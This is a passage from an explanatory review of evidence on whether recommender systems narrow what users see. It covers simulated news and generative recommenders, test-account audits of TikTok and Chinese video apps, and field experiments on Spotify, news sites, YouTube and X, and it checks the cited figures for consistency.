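A ranker that learns from its own recommendations might still narrow the range of content it recommends if it has no exploration or rules for variety. Wang and colleagues tested seven news recommenders over many rounds of simulated clicks, using real reading data from MIND (Microsoft News, with a million users and 20 categories) and Adressa (a Norwegian newspaper's website). For most of the models, the top 20 recommendations covered fewer categories and had lower category entropy as the rounds went on. The table gives their results, with entropy apparently measured in bits.

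| Recommender | MIND: categories in top 20 | MIND: entropy | Adressa: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| TANR | 4.7 | 1.64 | 1.90 |
| NRMS | 5.1 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| NPA | 5.1 | 1.69 | 1.89 |
| Hi-Fi Ark | 4.6 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| LSTUR | 6.1 | 2.79 | 1.25 |
| DKN | 7.4 | 2.85 | 1.98 |

None of the recommenders ended on a single category. NAML, the narrowest, was as varied on MIND as a list split evenly between 2.4 categories, and DKN was as varied as one split evenly between 7.2. DKN uses outside knowledge about how articles' subjects are related, which Wang and colleagues think helps it recommend articles beyond the reader's usual topics. They attribute LSTUR's high entropy on MIND to its separate model of long-term interests, which has little data to learn from in Adressa's single week. But LSTUR's category count and entropy on MIND can't both be right, because lists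 with an average of 6.1 categories can't have an average entropy above 2.6 bits.

The narrowing was fastest in the first ten rounds and then levelled off. For NRMS on MIND, the number of categories settled between rounds 20 and 30. But in the bandit model, a type with a positive click gap keeps losing share unless the algorithm reserves some for it. The levelling-off is consistent with the ranking example above, where the best sport stories keep their places however long the system runs, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

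The result also depends on how far down the list one looks. NRMS covered 5.1 categories in its top 20, 10.3 in its top 50 and 13.0 in its top 100, and the other models also reached about 13 there. A feed that draws every story from the same sampling distribution has the same expected mix at the top and bottom of the page. But a ranked feed tends to put the reader's favourite types first, so someone who reads only the first few stories gets a narrower selection than someone who keeps scrolling.

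Wang and colleagues also tried epsilon-greedy exploration. It raised the entropy of NRMS by 11% on MIND and 3% on Adressa, while accuracy measures changed by only about 2%. The number of categories in the top 20 hardly changed, so exploration appears to have made the mix more even without adding new topics.

### Generative recommenders

The seven news models all score individual articles. *Generative recommenders* instead describe each item by a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and generate a recommendation one code at a time, as a language model generates text. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these systems, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec.

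The RecLoop simulation uses Amazon product data rather than news. It has 4,905 simulated users for 2,420 office products and 19,412 for 11,924 toys and games. A language model plays each user, starting from a profile based on a real customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offers every user five products, each user picks one, and the recommender retrains on the picks.

Category entropy fell in most settings. The conventional systems lost variety fastest at the start, while the generative ones lost it more slowly and less steadily. At one level of toy categories, OneRec's entropy stayed above its starting value.

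Yang and colleagues also measured how much different users' lists overlapped, dividing the number of products that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of five score 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the system distributes its recommendations over products. It is zero if all products appear equally often and close to 1 if a few get nearly all the recommendations.

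| Recommender | Final overlap, office | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

For office products, the generative systems kept users' lists more distinct. The results for toys are less favourable to them than the paper's summary suggests. Of the four systems, OneRec ended with the most overlap between users' lists, and Mamba4Rec spread its recommendations most evenly over products. All four increasingly favoured a small set of popular products in both datasets.

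The generative systems also came to use a narrower range of internal codes. For office products, the entropy of TIGER's codes fell by 54% at the coarsest level, 40% at the middle level and 13% at the finest. Its ten most common first codes, out of 256, accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The first code selects a broad region of the catalogue, so TIGER was still recommending different products, but from far fewer regions. The entropy of OneRec's codes fell less, by between 13% and 19% at each level. Larger versions of OneRec kept more of their codes in use. On the toy data, the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, used 129 of the 256 coarsest codes in the last cycle, while a version a sixth of its size used 63.

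A user in this simulation sees only 75 recommendations in total. If a bandit algorithm learned from one reader with mild preferences, its recommendations would barely have begun to narrow by then. RecLoop's recommenders learn from thousands of picks per cycle in one shared model, which probably explains much of why they narrow so quickly. This sharing also resembles the pooled contexts in the bandit model, where one reader's feed depends on other people's clicks.

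The size of these effects is weak evidence about real feeds. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not check the simulated users against real behaviour. The simulated users had to pick one of the five products every time, so the recommender got a choice to learn from even when the list was dull. Real people can ignore such a list or leave. The systems also had no rules for variety like those in X's code.

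### What carries over from the bandit result

The bandit argument is right about the pressure towards narrowing. X's scoring stage adds up the expected reactions to each post separately, so it doesn't reward variety for its own sake. Like the bandit, a ranker that learns from the stories it has displayed gets no feedback on those it left out.

With little exploration, that blind spot can be worse than in the bandit algorithms. Suppose a reader clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, and a greedy system has shown 20 of each. The chance that the reader has clicked on at least one sport story but no politics stories is about 7%. In that case, the system estimates the click rate for politics at zero and never shows politics again. Real rankers are less fragile because they also learn from similar readers and use more than a story's type to rank it. But unlike UCB and Thompson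 sampling, they aren't guaranteed to find the reader's favourite type eventually.

The prediction that one type of content will eventually fill the feed does not apply to real feeds, because it assumes a single best arm that stays available. A ranked feed chooses from a changing stock of stories, and the best one may be about sport today and politics tomorrow. Even a system that made no mistakes and optimized only for clicks could show the same reader both. The formulas for how quickly a weaker type disappears don't apply either, because they describe algorithms that draw repeatedly from the same few arms and explore in a particular way.

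This weakens the second part of Celis and Vishnoi's hypothesis, which treats the feed as a series of draws from the sampling distribution. On X, retrieval, author limits and the variety step determine what the user sees along with the learned preferences, and some of them counteract others. The code shows the direction of each effect, but measuring how one-sided the resulting feed is requires the live platform.

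## What automated test accounts find on live platforms

Outsiders can measure a live feed by opening accounts on the platform, letting software operate them and recording what appears. Researchers call such a *test account* a sock puppet. An audit usually takes five steps:

1. The researchers create new accounts, so that no earlier activity affects the feed.
2. They give each account an interest. An account might search for cooking videos and watch 25 of them, which is known as *seeding*.
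3. The account then reacts to the feed by a fixed rule, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else.
4. A list of hashtags or a language model assigns each video to a topic.
5. The researchers track each topic's share of the feed over time, often against a control account that skips everything.

Researchers control what automated accounts do, so they can change one behaviour at a time, which is hard to do with people. However, scripted accounts behave less like real users, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Small choices in the script can also affect the results. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, found that the video from which an account started browsing affected its recommendations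 much more than the 32 videos it had watched beforehand. They argue that such choices help explain why some audits find that YouTube promotes fringe videos and others find that it favours popular ones.

### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through TikTok's website with US locations, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. TikTok showed these accounts more than 80,000 different videos. The polarizing topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the flat-earth conspiracy theory, and each September account took one side of one topic. Cooking was a neutral interest.

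A language model checked whether each video matched the account's topic and side, using the video's description and a transcript of its audio. On videos the researchers had labelled by hand, it classified the topic correctly in 95–98% of cases and the side in 90–100%. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. After seeding and a day's wait, each account spent up to an hour a day on the feed, for 15 days in September and nine in January.

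Half of the September accounts started by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a polarizing topic. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Only the accounts whose polarizing topic was politics still got a few videos on it. After three days, the accounts searched for and watched 25 more videos on their polarizing topic, but this hardly changed the feed.

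The other 32 accounts started with only the polarizing topic but still watched any cooking video the feed showed them. Their results differed sharply by topic.

| Seeded topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on that topic | Course over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | largest topic from the second day on, with cooking at about 25% |
| Flat earth | 735 | grew at first, then fell behind cooking after five days |
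| Vaccination | 126 | a few at the start, then displaced by cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | almost none, while cooking grew |

Pecher and colleagues estimate that roughly 60–80% of the videos were about politics and 10–20% were outside both interests. With cooking at 25%, these shares can add up to 100% only if politics was near the bottom of its range. The paper's appendix gives much lower shares for the politics accounts, with 3,010 politics videos out of 7,677 (39%) and 9% cooking. Part of the difference in shares may come from the first day and from two periods, late on days 3 and 6, when only about 20% of the videos were relevant, but this doesn't explain why the two counts of politics videos differ. The exact share of politics is therefore uncertain, though it was well above the share of cooking in both sets of figures.

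### How the TikTok results compare with the bandit model

The bandit model predicts the fast rise in relevant videos. Exponential weights would also produce a stable mix of politics and cooking, because the accounts watched both. Under this rule, two types with the same click rate keep their starting ratio while all the others disappear.

The starting ratio could also explain why cooking won so often. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that cooking made up 8.5% of the TikTok feed of an account that skipped everything. If cooking starts at 8.5% and vaccination at 0.5%, a feed that learns by exponential weights ends up with 94% cooking and 6% vaccination, even if the account watches every video on both. Seeding with equal numbers of videos was meant to remove this initial difference, but may not have.

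A tie can't explain the flat-earth accounts, where the seeded topic led at first and then lost. It may have lost because the accounts rewarded cooking more often, watching every cooking video but skipping videos from the opposing side of their polarizing topic. Accounts seeded with pro-vaccination videos got videos for and against vaccination in numbers that did not differ significantly. If half of the vaccination videos were from the opposing side, the accounts watched 50% of vaccination videos and 100% of cooking videos, so a bandit algorithm would favour cooking. Politics accounts mostly got videos from their own side, so the gap between their watch rates for politics and cooking was small. This would account for much of the pattern without any special treatment of misinformation.

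Pecher and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that TikTok treats the misinformation-related topics differently. To see whether popularity could be the reason, they added up the usage figures for each topic's ten most common hashtags. The totals were 177.6 million for cooking, 31.1 million for US politics, 22.3 million for vaccination, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. They call cooking and politics similarly popular, although cooking's total is almost six times as high, so popularity may well have helped cooking. But popularity can't be the only reason, because flat earth had half climate change's total, yet the flat earth accounts got over 100 times as many videos on their topic as the climate change accounts did.

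Moderation probably affected the climate change results, since TikTok's search often blocked queries about climate change with a message that the topic was unavailable. But a simple misinformation filter doesn't explain the flat-earth results. Accounts seeded with flat-earth claims got plenty of videos making such claims, while accounts seeded with debunking videos got only about eight videos on the topic in 15 days.

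The share of relevant videos levelled off near 80%, even for accounts that watched every relevant video. A bandit algorithm with a fixed rate of exploration would also stop short of 100%, but it would explore evenly over time, whereas the politics accounts had two distinct bursts. Advertising may explain much of the remaining fifth. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) found that about one in four videos was an ad and one in 20 was a livestream. The test accounts in *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) saw ads at a similar rate, with 12,608 ads and 42,819 videos in one study. If Pecher and colleagues counted most ads as unrelated, that left little room for exploration. Platforms can also deliberately limit how much of a feed one interest fills. According to *CLEAR* (2026), Instagram tracks how much of a user's feed each interest fills and shows less of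 those that fill too much.

The four January accounts watched left-leaning and right-leaning US political videos equally, both during seeding and in the feed. If the paper's scale from −1 to 1 measures the difference between the two sides' shares, their feeds were about 85% left-leaning at the start and 90% at the end. In that case, all four feeds must have leaned left by the end, provided the accounts saw similar numbers of political videos. If each feed had been equally likely to lean left or right, independently of the others, all four would lean the same way one time in eight.

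The paper reports a far smaller p-value, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is possible only by counting many observations from each account. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) highlights this problem by distinguishing audits that treat every video as independent from those that first combine each account's results. Pecher and colleagues themselves suggest that news events in January may have produced the skew.

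### Two simulated people on Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou

Few people watch everything on one topic and skip the rest. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) based the test accounts in *PersonaAct* on two real users of Chinese short-video apps. They recorded 1,719 of these users' viewing decisions, had a program interview them about their habits, and trained a model to predict from a video's images and sound how long each person would watch. For the first user, the predictions were off by 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for an untrained model. For the second, training barely changed the average error of 19 seconds, so the account imitated that user only loosely.

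The researchers counted how many categories appeared in each stretch of 50 videos on new Bilibili accounts. After 800 videos, the number had fallen by 20% for the first simulated person and 40% for the second. Both feeds were still far from showing a single type of content.

To find out how easily an account can get out of a narrow feed, Zhao and colleagues let each simulated person watch 400 videos and then reversed the behaviour for another 400. A video that the person would have watched for unusually long now got an unusually short viewing, and vice versa. If $P$ and $P'$ are the shares of each category before and after the reversal, and $M$ is their average, the *Bubble Escape Potential* is

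$$\mathrm{BEP} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, M) .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here summed over categories and measured in bits. The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the two feeds have no category in common. With two categories, a change from 90/10 to 50/50 scores 0.15, and a full swap from 90/10 to 10/90 scores 0.53. (The name comes from *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, which defines it differently, as the ratio between the numbers of categories shown to simulated users who seek variety and to those who don't.)

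| Platform | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, hardly responded to the second person's reversal. Its score may even reflect almost no change, because two samples from an unchanged feed differ by chance. With 100 equally common categories, two sets of 400 videos from the same feed would score about 0.09.

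A high score doesn't mean the feed became broader, either. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of the first person's feed after the reversal, and two new music categories took the top places. But the feed stayed about as concentrated, with the ten largest categories making up about half of it both before and after.

### Skipping, "Not Interested" and the return of a topic

TikTok users who are tired of a topic can skip its videos or mark them "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues compared the two methods on accounts with identical histories. To create these accounts, they recorded the viewing data that one account's app sent to TikTok and sent the same data from four new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the next 200 recommendations contained about as many cooking videos on the four copies as on the original.

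The original accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 videos, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching everything on their topic. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, and fitness made up 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copied accounts that kept watching it. The share was 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". Marking the videos reduced the share more than skipping them, even though the accounts that did so watched each cooking video first.

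The skipping result suggests that TikTok doesn't weigh all feedback equally. An account that had watched 89 cooking videos and then skipped 32 would still have watched 74% of the cooking videos it had seen. An algorithm that averaged this record would keep recommending cooking. TikTok's feed adjusted within 200 videos, so it probably gives recent behaviour more weight or counts a skip as worse than a missing click. Either would make a narrow feed easier to leave than in the basic bandit model, at least for accounts with a short history.

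Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison five times for each topic. After both copies had rejected the topic for 200 videos, one started watching it again while the other kept rejecting it. The researchers counted the topic as having returned if the first copy got significantly more of it than the second over the next 200 videos.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
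|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A topic could come back within 200 videos, a few hours of viewing at most. The table probably understates how often this happens, because the test required 99% confidence. With a two-sided test, a feed with 24 videos on the topic would not count as a return if the twin's feed had 10. But the table may overstate how often it happens to real users, because the accounts that changed course watched every video on the topic again, and someone who gives in occasionally sends a much weaker signal.

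### How long the findings last

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two well-known TikTok audits, Boeker and Urman's from 2022 and *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* by Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024). The work took about nine person-months. The code for the first audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the second no longer worked. TikTok's pages had changed since the original audits, and they changed several more times during the work. The platform banned five accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

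Some of the conclusions also changed. Following an account had the strongest influence on the feed in the earlier audits, but in the new one watching videos had the strongest influence, and watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it once. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar in 2022 but only 10% similar in 2025.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a change at TikTok. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. The recommender may never have received the missing likes and follows, which would make watching look more important than it is. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may not have affected the feed.

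The choice of measure also affected the results, making location appear decisive in one case and moderately important in the other. When Mosnar and colleagues measured the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, the feeds of most accounts abroad were about a tenth as similar to US feeds as US feeds were to one another. When they counted two videos as matching if they shared at least one hashtag, similarity to US feeds was about 65% for accounts abroad and 80–90% for other US accounts.

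The finding about the overall level of personalization did hold up. About 36% of videos carried a hashtag matching the account's interests, within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues had estimated from real users' first 1,000 videos. Other audits, with different accounts and ways of labelling videos, found very different shares.

| Audit | What the accounts did | Share of the feed matching the interest |
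|---|---|---|
| *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) | liked political posts on TikTok (one account, following German politics) | 9.7% |
| *Platforms' Research API Data Access* | liked political posts on Instagram (one account, following US politics) | 41% |
| Mosnar and colleagues | liked videos with popular hashtags or watched them for longer | 36% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | watched one topic for 200 videos | 38–44.5% |
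| Pecher and colleagues | watched, liked and bookmarked for up to 15 days | up to about 80% |

These shares suggest that no single number describes how strongly a platform concentrates its feeds, because the result depends on what the account does and for how long. They can't be used to rank platforms or to show a trend over time.

Slow publication can also leave audits out of date. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, using a language model to choose each account's reactions. They found more political and right-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Their paper is dated July 2026, six months after X released code for a redesigned feed, so their findings apply to an earlier system. The audit would have to be repeated to find out whether the result still holds.

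### What test accounts cannot show

A test account that watches every cooking video and nothing else has a gap of 100 percentage points between its click rates for cooking and for other videos. Under exponential weights with two types of content and a step size of 0.1, its feed goes from half cooking to 99% cooking in about 46 rounds. With click rates of 20% and 10%, the same change would take about 460 rounds. Because the account shows no interest in anything but cooking, a feed full of cooking videos is not evidence that the algorithm exaggerates users' tastes.

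The bandit model predicts that even a mild preference ends in a one-sided feed. Researchers could test this by running one group of accounts that watch 60% of cooking videos and 50% of fitness videos, chosen at random, and another group that watch 90% and 10%. If the first group's feeds stayed mixed in the long run, the platform would be behaving more like the ranker in the previous section. None of the TikTok audits here varied the gap between the two watch rates in this way. PersonaAct comes closest to testing mild preferences, but with only two simulated people and at most 800 videos, it can't show where a feed eventually settles.

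Audits also can't separate the effect of the learning rule from the effects of the rest of the platform. If eight accounts together get only six climate videos in 15 days, the platform may have few such videos, restrict them, or predict from other users' behaviour that they will do badly. TikTok's own explanations for why it shows a video are little help. *From Scroll to Sale* recounts an earlier audit in which TikTok said it was showing an account a video because the account had commented on similar ones, although the account had never commented on anything.

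Test accounts are also usually new, and a platform may explore more with a new account than with one that has years of history. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that even well-trained accounts depend on the auditors' assumptions about how people behave. Real users have several interests, follow friends, search for things and stop scrolling when they get bored.

Kaplan and colleagues gave accounts with the same history different instructions, so they can attribute the difference between the accounts' feeds to those instructions. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* recommends that outside auditors who lack the platform's cooperation draw only "bounded, correlational conclusions", which is too cautious for an experiment like this. But the size of the effect applies to accounts that reject every video on a topic, 200 videos in a row. Users who complain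 that "Not Interested" doesn't work for them may still be right, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge.

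## What studies of real users show about exposure and opinion

Accounts with invented interests, like those Pecher and colleagues used, can show how a platform responds to behaviour, but not how often real people end up with narrow feeds. Research on real users has to determine whether algorithms narrow what people see beyond their own choices, and whether a narrower feed changes what they think.

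A feed can be narrow by topic without being narrow by political side, and vice versa. Ten political stories, five from the left and five from the right, have a category entropy of zero by topic and 1 bit by side. Five sport stories and five left-wing political stories have an entropy of 1 bit by topic, but all the politics comes from one side. The bandit argument predicts both kinds of narrowing, since a content type can be a topic, such as sport, or a political side, such as conservative-leaning news. Most experiments measure only the political side, so a feed measured as balanced could still contain only politics.

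### How much people narrow their own choices

Nguyen and co-workers found in 2014 that users of the film site MovieLens watched increasingly similar films over time, even without recommendations. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduced this narrowing in a simulation whose users judge untried items by similar ones they already know. In the simulation, recommendations reduced the narrowing for each user but made different users' choices more alike.

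*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two well-known studies of political news. Bakshy and co-workers (2015) studied Facebook and attributed people's engagement with agreeable content mainly to their own choices. Flaxman and co-workers (2016) studied news browsing and linked search engines and social media to greater ideological distance between readers. They also found that these channels exposed individual readers to more content from the side they liked less, so the study is mixed evidence for filter bubbles.

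Later data from large platforms show that many people's feeds do become narrower. In *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (2023), Piao and co-workers analysed behaviour on a video platform and on Microsoft News. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*, more than 57% of active users had lower information entropy after a year than at the start. The range of topics narrowed, so a user who started with celebrities, sport, animals and more might end up with only a few of these.

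The 57% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts falls in entropy of any size, and about half of users would show a fall if their entropy merely varied by chance. The study also had no comparison group without recommendations, so the data can't separate the algorithm's influence from the kind of narrowing that Nguyen and co-workers saw on MovieLens. The sample size is unclear too. The announcement mentions 570 million users, while Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* mentions more than 500 million records, which seems more plausible.

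Piao and co-workers' explanation resembles the bandit model. The algorithm matches new content to what the user saw before. Positive feedback strengthens the match, while negative feedback and random exploration weaken it. Unlike the bandit model, theirs also predicts critical transitions between a diverse state, a partial cocoon and a deep cocoon.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which analysed the videos that TikTok recommended to its users, found that recommendations became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. People spent much of each day's viewing time on a small number of topics, but those topics changed frequently, whereas the favourite type in the basic bandit model never changes. When a feed's topics change, a study of a single day will find more concentration than one that averages over many weeks.

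### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues tested the effect of personalization in an experiment on the streaming service Spotify from 18 April to 2 May 2019. The participants were 852,937 premium users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast there. All of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music history and demographic information. The control group's recommendations relied less on personal data, showing the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

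Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average category entropy of their listening was 11.5% lower in the group with personalized recommendations, at about 0.79 bits instead of 0.89. This is equivalent to an even split over about 1.7 categories instead of 1.9.

The comparison isn't strictly causal, because personalization also changed who streamed a podcast at all, but Holtz and colleagues estimate a drop of about the same size for people who would have streamed one in either group. They can't tell how much of the drop came from the personalized picks having fewer category tags each.

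As each person's listening narrowed, it also became more different from other people's. A measure of how far each user's listening was from the average mix rose by 6.0%. To see how both can happen, suppose the popular list leads everyone to play half comedy and half true crime. Each person's entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of everyone's listening combined. Personalization then gives a quarter of the users only comedy, a quarter only true crime, a quarter only sport and a quarter only business. Each person's entropy falls to zero, while the combined entropy rises to 2 bits.

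The Spotify result shows the effect of personalizing once, not of a system that keeps learning. Spotify fixed the ten recommendations in advance and removed the row as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast. A bandit algorithm would have used that first choice to select the next ten.

Listening also narrowed slightly in parts of the app that the experiment did not change, where entropy was 3.3% lower in the treatment group. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect users' preferences, but entropy could also fall there without any change in taste if people discover a podcast on the home screen and play the next episode from their library.

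Personalization doesn't always reduce the variety of what each person consumes. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which recommendations left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but reduced variety across all customers. Aridor and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference between Lee and Hosanagar's results and those of the Spotify experiment to the algorithms, settings and measures used. Lee and Hosanagar counted products, while the Spotify experiment counted categories.

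### Personalized and edited news pages

The field experiment closest to the bandit model took place on the homepage of a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) randomly assigned each visit to control or treatment. The editor arranged the whole page in control visits, while in treatment visits an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article the editor had placed further down. The algorithm estimated the reader's chance of clicking on each category and took an article from the category with the highest estimate, so its arms were in effect content types.

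Clicks on the personalized position rose by about 4%. To measure concentration, Claussen and colleagues summed the squares of each category's share of a reader's clicks and multiplied by 10,000. This index was 5% higher for the personalized position and 0.5% higher for the rest of the page. Its average was about 7,500. For a reader of only two categories, a 5% increase from 7,500 means going from an 85/15 split of clicks to 88/12.

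The study compares visits by the same readers, so lasting differences in taste can't explain the result. For people who had read a lot of politics before the experiment, politics made up an even larger share of their reading in treatment visits. The treatment was also very mild, since the fourth position attracts only about 3% of the site's clicks. However, the narrowing result comes from a working paper, and the abstract of the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), covers only clicks.

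The experiment also confirms that individual readers provide too little data for the algorithm to learn quickly. It got more clicks than the editor only from readers with more than five recorded visits, and the least active quarter of readers visited three times or fewer.

At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, personalization appeared to have the opposite effect. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the newspaper's mobile front page on about 58,000 subscribers between 30 November 2023 and 2 January 2024. The control version ranked articles by popularity, recency and click record. The personalized version gave 20% of the weight to a score based on what the subscriber and similar readers had clicked on. In both versions, editors chose the pool of articles and placed seven or eight of them by hand.

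With personalization, the share of displayed articles that subscribers clicked on rose from 52% to 60%. The Gini coefficient of article views across the newspaper's sections fell from 0.650 to 0.615, which means views were spread a little more evenly. The coefficient for clicks fell from 0.552 to 0.542.

These figures pool all subscribers, so they can't show whether individual feeds became broader. Holzleitner and colleagues describe the result as more diversified exposure, which is true of the readership as a whole.

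The measured effect of personalization also depends on the page it is compared with. A page that ranks mainly by popularity shows everyone the same few big stories, so almost any personal adjustment will move some readers towards smaller sections. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, also found more diverse reading with a recommender than with non-personalized editorial rankings. Their two studies with a Dutch financial newspaper covered more than 1,200 users over a month and a half.

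### Bots that replay real people's histories

Measuring how much an algorithm adds to a person's own choices requires knowing what they would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with bots that replayed real viewing histories. The histories were recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 from a representative US panel of 87,988 desktop users, and the bots ran in early 2023.

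For each of 125 histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar, and one picked a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and defined the user's preference as

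$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}} ,$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the partisanship of what the person watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ that of what a recommendation-following bot watched. A positive value means that the person chose more partisan videos than the algorithm would have supplied.

For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the difference was small. When the person was a heavy viewer of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations watched noticeably less partisan content than the person did. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 such videos add roughly one standard deviation. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The recommendations did not become more partisan as the bots kept following them.

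This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations at the time were not pushing partisan viewers further than they went on their own. It is weaker evidence against the bandit argument, because the bots that followed recommendations watched whatever was at the top of the list, regardless of its type. They effectively clicked on every type at the same rate, so no difference in click rates could narrow their feeds.

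The formula also doesn't fully separate choice from algorithm. The real person chose those 60 videos partly from YouTube's recommendations, and may have acquired some of their tastes there, but the formula counts all of this as preference. The study can't detect narrowing by topic either, because a list of videos on a single topic would count as moderate if the channels were politically neutral.

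In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before it. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. It also took longer to adjust when the bot had a longer history. YouTube's homepage therefore behaves more like a bandit algorithm that accumulates evidence about a user, while the sidebar depends mostly on recent viewing.

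Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so the results don't refute earlier complaints. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### The dispute over how common filter bubbles are

The replay study and several reviews support researchers who think filter bubbles are rare. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that only three of 25 experiments provided evidence of a filter bubble. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, another review, concludes that online echo chambers may play a smaller role than people commonly assume and are smaller than offline ones.

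Some feeds add content from the opposing political side. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred US users would see in their algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Both shares are low, which suggests that the accounts Democrats chose to follow limited their exposure more than the algorithm did.

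*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment in which Twitter and outside academics assigned about two million users to different feeds. They found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Favouring one side for all users is a bias, but not a filter bubble, which would show left-wing users more left-wing content and right-wing users more right-wing content.

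People who think personalization narrows what users see can reply that most of this evidence concerns politics. The experiments on Spotify and the German news site measured topics for individual users, and both found narrowing, even though one changed only a single row of podcasts and the other a single position on a page. A feed that personalizes every item and keeps learning for years could narrow topics much more. The review's count of three out of 25 is also a poor estimate of how common filter bubbles are, because some of the other 22 experiments did not address whether one existed.

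Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts from X by the kind of account that wrote them, which allows a rough check of something closer to topics.

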